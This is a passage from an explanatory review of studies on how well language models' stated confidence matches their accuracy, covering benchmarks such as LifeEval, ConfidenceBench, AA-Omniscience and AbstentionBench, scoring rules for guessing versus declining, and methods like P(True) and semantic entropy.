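where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person survives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. The researchers can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, without waiting for a right or wrong outcome. They also know how hard each question is, since the tables give the success rate of the best possible guess. That ceiling averaged 56.8% over the whole set. The reasoning models' guesses reached 54.2% and those of the other models, which the study calls chat models, 52.8%. The guesses were nearly as good as they could be, so the models differed mainly in their confidence.

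With a margin of one year, the hardest level, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

Reasoning models adjusted much better than chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48. Michael and colleagues also calculated the slope at which overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1, with an average confidence of about 80%.

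Some models may have memorised the tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check every written answer for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3. Removing all suspect answers left only 35 to 45 questions for each of these three models, too few for a comparison. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692 questions left and still had a slope of 0.18, while GPT-4o had 706 left and a slope of 0.60. So the advantage of at least one reasoning model did not come from recalling the tables.

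However, LifeEval measures something narrower than confidence in a fact. Anyone can tell from the question that a guess at a lifespan is unlikely to be right to within a year. When asked about an obscure prize, the model can't judge its chances from the question alone and has to assess whether its own memory is right.

### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. They call this the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the simplest explanation, which is regression to the mean.

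Suppose confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right. A change in difficulty then moves accuracy fully but moves confidence only part of the way, and confidence stays closer to its usual level. If $a$ is accuracy, $c$ average confidence, and $m$ the level at which the two agree, a simple version is

$$c = m + b(a - m), \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the overconfidence:

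$$c - a = (1-b)(m - a)$$

This is positive when accuracy is below $m$ and negative when it is above. For a line through LifeEval's hardest and easiest levels, $b$ is about 0.56 and $m$ is about 66%. So confidence moved by just over half as much as it should have, and the models were overconfident wherever the chance of success was below about two thirds.

Selection can also produce this effect. If a researcher sorts questions by how badly a model did on them, the "hard" group will include questions where the model was just unlucky, and the model's confidence on those will look too high. LifeEval rules this out because its measure of difficulty comes from the life tables, not from the models' results.

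So an average such as 88% against 79% depends partly on the test. Adding more science trivia could shrink the gap, and adding more logic puzzles could widen it. But the account doesn't explain the level $m$, which evidently isn't the same everywhere. On BoolQ the 11 models averaged 82% accuracy, well above 66%, and were still overconfident by ten points. Michael and colleagues suggest two further causes. A model can lack relevant information without any sign that it is missing, and training on human ratings may reward an assured tone. Their experiment doesn't test either suggestion.

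### ConfidenceBench

In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have been trained on them. The questions fall into four groups of 50: spatial puzzles, exact calculation, recall of a particular word in a well-known book, and unknowable questions. Each model answered every question three times.

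Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. That sounds damning, but the baseline is stricter than it looks. Someone who is wrong three times in four and says so earns a low penalty, because the outcome is fairly predictable. Model A in the invented example of 100 questions was perfectly calibrated, yet its score of 0.21 is worse than the random guesser's. A fairer comparison for each model is the score it would get by stating its own overall accuracy on every question, which is $a(1-a)$:

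| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

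By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 fell below the random baseline, but its confidence was informative. The confidence figures from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were about as informative as giving every answer the same confidence. Those from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, were much worse than that. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether they were right.

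Newer Claude models had better Brier scores, and greater accuracy explains only part of the improvement. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%, while the Brier score improved from 0.183 to 0.145. More computation before answering may also help. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort and about 0.12 at the standard and high settings, although scores varied by about 0.01 between runs.

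The unknowable questions have definite answers that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. The ideal response is a guess with 25% confidence, and the stronger models did state about 25%. But they guessed right far more than a quarter of the time, so they count as underconfident. Presumably some options were more plausible than others, and the models picked the likelier ones without raising their confidence to match. The prompt may have encouraged this by defining 25 as random guessing, since a model could then use 25 to mean "I don't know" without estimating its chances of being right.

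The human baseline came from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, with a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.053, which was lower than any model's. The best models therefore matched one person on these 200 questions, but comparing them with people in general would require larger samples.

### Comparisons with people

For *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran five studies between late 2023 and March 2025 with paid participants and the free versions of popular chatbots. Two asked factual questions, and each used 110 people and 100 conversations per model.

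One task was a trivia game about sport, history and popular culture. A typical question was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024 (69 did). The other task was about an unnamed American university, with questions such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's. The data were not online, so neither people nor chatbots could look up the answers. After a few practice questions with feedback, participants predicted how many they would get right. They then rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

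| | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivia, 22 questions** | | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| **University, 30 questions** | | | | |
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
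| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o estimated that it would get about three quarters of the questions right in each game, but it got 63% and 54%. The two Claude models' estimates were closer to their actual scores than people's estimates were to theirs. Across all five studies, the models' estimates were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 such comparisons, about as accurate in four and less accurate in seven.

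The AUROC column is harder to interpret. Every question had two options, so guessing would get half of them right, and people did little better than that. When nearly every answer is a guess, confidence ratings can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so an AUROC near 0.5 may reflect the questions more than anyone's self-knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.65 on trivia is more informative because the model got 73% of the answers right.

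Comparing the estimates made before and after the task shows whether doing it changes a model's confidence. The models got no feedback during the scored rounds, so they could base any revision only on the questions themselves. In the most extreme case, a drawing game in another of the studies, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to identify 20 sketches. It predicted that it would get ten right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. People playing the same game estimated their own scores more accurately afterwards than they had beforehand.

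Cash and colleagues conclude that models largely fail to learn from experience, perhaps because they lack the feeling of struggling to remember, which people can draw on. In the factual games, however, the contrast between people and models is weaker than this conclusion suggests. People's estimates did not become reliably more accurate after the trivia, and improved only marginally after the university questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved in both games, Gemini's got worse in both, and GPT-4o's barely changed. A model also tends to repeat itself, so the 100 conversations with each one can't be treated as 100 independent participants.

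### The same facts with answer options

Most of these experiments give the model a choice of answers, whereas a person looking something up usually asks an open question. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, compared the two formats on SimpleQA, using models from 2024. Each model answered every question once in open form and once as a choice between the right answer and three false ones that GPT-4o mini had written.

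On open-ended questions, GPT-4o got 35% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.450. When it was given answer options, it got 73% right and its ECE fell to 0.037. Llama 3 8B went from 5% to 44% right, and its ECE fell from 0.810 to 0.361. When asked an open-ended question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a model answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence, but the recipient was Michio Sugeno.

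Chhikara concludes that answer options improve the match between confidence and accuracy, at least in larger models. This seems to be because accuracy rose while stated confidence hardly changed. In all six models, the fall in expected calibration error was within six points of the rise in accuracy, as would happen if a model kept stating the same high confidence but got more answers right. GPT-4o looks well calibrated with options because its usual confidence happens to be close to its 73% accuracy on that test.

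A low expected calibration error (ECE) on a multiple-choice test doesn't mean a model will be well calibrated on open questions about the same facts. The ECE on open questions is the relevant figure for someone who relies on a chatbot's memory to look things up, and it was very poor for the models of 2024.

### Questions with several right answers

Open questions often have more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a set of 12,000 questions that each have one, two, four or six right answers. The wording stays the same as the number of answers changes. For example, "Name one person who received this award between these years" has one right answer if the span is a single year and six if it is long enough.

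Llama 3.1 70B, the model reported in most detail, correctly answered 48.0% of the questions with one right answer and 61.7% of those with six. Its stated confidence fell slightly, from 94.8% to 92.3%. Its overconfidence therefore shrank from 47 percentage points to 31, mostly because the questions with six right answers were easier.

Other measures of confidence fell much further. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. If someone asks a model ten times for an over-the-counter painkiller, and it names ibuprofen six times and paracetamol four times, all ten answers are right, but ibuprofen's confidence measured by agreement is only 0.6. The effect is stronger in larger models, which can produce more of the right answers and alternate between them. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, agreement was 15 points lower on questions with six right answers than on questions with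 one. In the 8-billion version, it was about 6 points lower.

Stated confidence avoids this fault, but mostly because it hardly responds to anything. On the questions with one right answer, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.80 for agreement. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, agreement fell to 0.75 but was still far better than stated confidence, at 0.56.

### From clinical questions to the models of late 2026

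The clearest example of stated confidence that is almost unrelated to accuracy comes from an early medical study. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each worded three ways. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The difference was no larger than six points for any model, and Qwen2-7B was more confident when wrong.

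The weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B answered 46% of questions correctly, with a stated confidence of about 76%. GPT-4o answered 74% correctly, with a stated confidence of 63%, so it was underconfident by 11 points. Its stated confidence was 64% for right answers and 59% for wrong ones, a gap too small for a doctor to pick out the wrong answers.

Later studies used different questions, so they can't show how much of the change is due to the models. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly did better than this on ConfidenceBench, where it used the whole range of numbers and was right more often when it gave higher confidence. Open models of up to 70 billion parameters still had the old problem at the start of 2026. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, analysed 685,000 answers to science and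 arithmetic questions from up to 20 such models. They found that stated confidence was systematically biased and only weakly related to correctness. Agreement between repeated answers was the best calibrated measure.

Calibration also depends on the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability in seven models on a multiple-choice knowledge test in English and African languages. The two were about equally well calibrated in English. Both were poorly calibrated in the African languages, and stated confidence was worse, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429 for token probability.

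Two small experiments cover the flagship models of late 2026, and neither tests recall of facts. In September, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several of these models on reading values from charts, using 34 questions in three variants each. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% right and stated an average confidence of 97.9%. Claude Fable 5 got the same score but stated 89.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.3% right and stated 97.8%. On a harder task, answering 41 financial questions from a folder of documents, Sánchez reports that models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. An audit of that test's automatic grader found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how strictly the grader marks.

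The other experiment is about research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly posed. For the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, and the model settled nine (10.3%), with proofs checked by computer.

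The model's ratings were better at ranking the problems than at predicting how many it would settle. Taken literally, they implied 54 solutions, but it settled only nine of the 87 problems. The AUROC was 0.71, although that figure is imprecise with so few successes. The model settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with time for only a few problems would have benefited from following the ratings.

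Part of the 51-point gap is probably regression to the mean again, caused by selection. The model kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, so if its ratings contain random error, it will tend to keep problems it overrated. Predicting whether a long effort will succeed is also a different task from judging an answer already given, so the result is weak evidence of how far to trust the same model on a date or a name.

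### What a stated number can show

The confidence a model states depends on how it is asked. Wang and colleagues put the same questions to Llama 3.1 70B in several ways. On questions with one right answer, it got 48% right. Its average confidence on these was 95% when it gave the number together with the answer, 82% when it had to list several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and 64% when a separate follow-up message asked it to assess the answer it had just given. None of these is the model's "real" confidence, so a claim that a model is overconfident by a certain number of points should specify the prompt.

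Asking a model for its confidence can also change its answer. In the African-language test, the prompt that asked for a stated confidence and the prompt used to measure token probability led to the same option only 73% of the time. A stated confidence therefore applies to the answer given with it, and may not apply to the answer the model would have given if asked only the question.

Within those limits the method is useful, because a reader who knows a model's track record on a certain kind of question can correct its stated confidence. LifeEval and Chhikara's experiment show that this correction stops working when the questions become harder or the format changes, because the model's confidence changes less than its accuracy does.

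These experiments can't settle where a model's stated confidence comes from. Cash and colleagues suggest that models may repeat the confidence people express in similar passages of the training text. Such a model would sound surer about football than about tax law without assessing its own memory of either. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions.

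A model may contain better information about what it knows even when its stated confidence is uninformative. On the MACE questions, Llama's repeated answers distinguished fairly well between facts it knew and facts it didn't, but the confidence number it wrote down mostly did not reflect this difference.

Finally, people seldom ask a chatbot for a percentage. They judge an answer's reliability from its wording, which none of these experiments scored. Michael and colleagues discarded the 54 responses with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for turning such phrases into a number.

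## Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers and allow declining

A model's choice to answer or decline is also a sign of its confidence, and researchers can record it without asking for a percentage. Several benchmarks rely on this choice. They consist of short factual questions that the model can decline to answer, and their scoring counts wrong answers separately from declined questions.

### SimpleQA's three grades

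OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and later benchmarks followed its format. A grading model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Depending on the formula, combining the three marks into one score can bring back the incentive to guess that right-or-wrong grading creates. SimpleQA's single-number summary is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted ones. With $c$ correct and $i$ incorrect answers to $N$ questions, it comes to

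$$F = \frac{2c}{N + c + i}$$

An extra guess adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score whether it is right or wrong, and a right guess also adds 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds $F/2$, where $F$ is the score without the guess. For example, a model with an F-score of 0.5 gains on average from any guess with more than a one in four chance of being right.

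Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model declines to answer whenever two answers disagree. With this safeguard, Grok 4's F-score falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48, but its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong answers rises from 2 to 21.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts points for wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

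An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded unclear ones. For example, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" makes sense only to someone with the source page open. The agent rewrote it to name the JavaScript operation that causes the error. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. The researchers also tested models from many developers on the questions to make sure the set was hard.

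Models get no documents or tools, so they answer from memory. The prompt asks for only the answer and tells models to say so if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A grading model sorts the replies into SimpleQA's three groups plus a fourth, partially correct. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The grader is strict about identifiers. It marks "1.5" incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, so some of the errors in the statistics are not made-up answers.

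In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions for version 1.1. It removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that models had come to answer too easily, added new questions, and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna had replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the grader. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the August update, which also covered other tests, moved most models by less than a point on its overall index.

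### Reading the scores

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined questions, and $N$ their total. The benchmark reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\,\frac{c-i}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. People often mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

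Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the current leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declined the remaining 9% or answered them only in part. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

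Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%. Its accuracy must be between roughly 45% and 66%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this rate is the lowest among models with at least 45% accuracy, which gives the lower limit. (The article's summary makes the common mistake of saying that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time".) The upper limit comes from the leaderboard, where the third-place model has a net score of 64. With such a low hallucination rate, Gemini 4 Carbon would have ranked above that model if its accuracy were over 66%.

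Within those limits, Carbon gave wrong answers to about 1 to 2% of all the questions, but it declined or only partly answered between a third and just over half.

Accuracy measures how likely a model is to supply a fact, and Fable's is higher. The hallucination rate matters to someone asking about things the model probably doesn't know. On such questions, Fable gave a false answer more than half the time and Carbon about one time in 25. Someone who already has an answer needs to know what share of the model's given answers are wrong. Excluding partial answers, that share is 12 out of 91 (13%) for Fable and between 2% and 5% for Carbon.

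Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, as the net score assumes. Carbon becomes the better choice when a wrong answer does sufficiently more harm. The threshold is between 1.2 and 3.5 times the good done by a right answer, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy.

### The same knowledge with more declining

A model can lower its hallucination rate without learning anything. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on another 20 and 20% on the last 30, and it can tell these groups apart. The results then depend on which groups it answers:

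| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 37 | 0 | 26 | 100% | 37% |
| Chance of 60% or more | 57 | 13 | 30 | 44 | 30% | 19% |
| Chance of 90% only | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 9% | 10% |

The hallucination rate falls with each row down the table, but the model also withholds more correct answers. The net score peaks in the middle row because, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

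A model that declined everything would have a rate of zero. Some very small models come close. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%.

Google lowered the hallucination rate between two of its models without losing right answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which means that it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower. An earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, lists the successor's accuracy as 55%, so wrong answers fell to about 22% of all questions. Declining at random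 would have removed right answers too, so the newer model seems to have declined mainly where it would have been wrong.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned to answer correctly 5 of the 9 questions in every hundred that it now declines or answers only in part. It would have 84 right, 12 wrong and 4 others, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%, though it made no new errors. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so Fable would lose about 0.4 index points.

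### From November 2025 to late 2026

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch, and only Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The share of wrong answers in this table is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
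|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 1.1 | 45–66% | 4% | 1–2% | 43–64 |

The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 79% in a year. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so an easier test can't explain the rise. Part of the gain came before the revision, when GPT-5.5 reached 57% on the original questions, according to an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

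Models have improved less uniformly at declining to answer. Fable's share of wrong answers is less than half that of Claude Opus 4.1, but its hallucination rate is higher. It answers many more questions correctly, but on the rest it guesses about as often as the older model did. Google's models have changed much more, with hallucination rates falling from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to about 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

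Among the open models of 2025, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The best model varied by subject, with Claude Opus 4.1 leading in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a definite answer. People also ask questions that lack one, such as how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, depend on recent events, leave out necessary details or have an unclear intent. The mathematics and science questions are ordinary test problems with the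 information before the final question removed.

AbstentionBench measured how often 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 declined to answer when they should have, counting caveats and requests for more information as declining. The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never declined on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed about the same. A small Llama model graded the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so narrow gaps between models mean little.

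Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, a DeepSeek R1 model and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Reasoning training reduced declining by 24% on average. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had targeted, where models often made up information missing from a question and solved the resulting problem. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its rate of declining stayed level or fell.

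The reward used in training is a likely cause. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a copy after each stage of post-training, so the researchers could see where the change occurred. The early stages, which used example dialogues and preference ratings, mostly made the model decline more often, except on questions with missing details. The last stage rewarded correct answers that could be checked, and the model declined less often. This supports Kalai and colleagues' incentive argument more directly than their own experiment does, though there is still no comparison model trained with a penalty for wrong answers.

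The reasoning models often detected the problem. Their written reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models internally recognise whether problems are solvable but fail to decline those that aren't. An instruction listing when to decline helped both kinds of model, with little increase in unnecessary declining.

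The finding does not hold for every reasoning model. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had already given mixed results. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of about 4% at its highest reasoning setting, so a model can reason at length and still decline when it can't recall the answer. However, that is a different ability from noticing that a question omits necessary information, such as a dog's weight. AA-Omniscience excludes ambiguous questions, so it can't show whether the newer models have become better at noticing such omissions.

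### What a yes-or-no choice leaves out

These tests don't distinguish an answer given at 55% confidence from one given at 99%, so researchers can't compute an expected calibration error or an AUROC for the answered questions, and a user can't tell which of Fable's answers belong to the wrong 13%. The tests also lose the information in hedged answers. In one of AA-Omniscience's grading examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. A reply that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, counts as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer and the reply would help a reader willing to check two names.

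Models taking AA-Omniscience are told that declining is better than being wrong. Users seldom say this, so the same model may guess more often in ordinary conversation. But the questions are deliberately hard, so a model that gets 12% of them wrong will probably make fewer errors on everyday ones. The questions are in English, often draw on American or British sources, and have a date, name or number as the answer. In a longer reply, a model can answer the main question correctly but add a false detail that these tests would not elicit. A model with a search tool could look up many of the facts it declines to give in these tests.

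## Confidence inside the model, confidence in its words, and what readers infer

A model's choice to answer or decline reveals only a little of what it computes about its own reliability. It also produces token probabilities and internal activations with every answer, some of which correlate with whether the answer is right. Readers don't see these directly. Information can be lost when the model states its confidence as a number or phrase, and again when the reader interprets it.

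### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They recorded the probability the model gave to (A), which they call P(True). This is a token probability, but it measures the model's judgement about the answer rather than how likely the answer's wording is.

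They arrived at this method after first testing multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated on these, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. But choosing a letter only requires weighing the options against each other. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell because the models were biased against choosing it. The models did better when they judged one proposed answer at a time. On a mixture of correct answers and random wrong ones, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

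The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 solved examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved calibration more than they improved how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

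Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. On new trivia questions, a predictor trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.86. Its AUROC was only 0.61 on a story-completion task, but rose to 0.85 when the training included that task and others. So even a good internal signal may need to be learned again for each kind of question.

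### Calibration before and after post-training

The GPT-4 chart that Kalai and Vempala reprinted comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It compares the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU with how often those options were right. The two matched much less closely after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice exams, the model was equally accurate on average before and after post-training, so it had apparently not lost knowledge.

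A model can become less well calibrated without losing information. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same drop in calibration in post-trained versions of their own models and largely corrected it with one adjustment, a "temperature" of 2.5, which worked on three different tests. This adjustment raises each option's probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to sum to one, so two options at 98% and 2% become 83% and 17%. Post-training had mostly pushed the probabilities towards the extremes, and a higher temperature easily reverses that.

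*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation based on what each stage of training rewards. Next-token prediction and training on example dialogues both use a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving accurate probabilities. Preference training, which makes replies that people liked more probable than those they rejected, does not use such a rule. Among the three versions of Mistral 7B in the study, the base model and the version trained on example dialogues were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated.

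A base model can help correct the confidence of a different company's assistant. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a small open base model, to adjust GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

### Semantic entropy

Token probability is a poor guide for free-text answers because it depends on the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty about meaning instead. They sample ten answers to the same question and group those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, a judgement they left to GPT-3.5. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

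$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

It is zero when all the answers mean the same and grows as they spread over more meanings.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Brier published his score, and no two answers have the same wording. Six name the *Monthly Weather Review*, three the *Journal of Applied Meteorology* and one the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*. The semantic entropy is

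$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, whatever they meant:

| Ten differently worded answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All name the right journal | 2.30 | 0 |
| Split 6, 3 and 1 between three journals | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 between five journals | 2.30 | 1.23 |
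| All name a different journal | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| All name the same wrong journal | 2.30 | 0 |

Simple agreement is 0.6 in both the second and third rows. Semantic entropy also reflects how widely the other four answers scatter.

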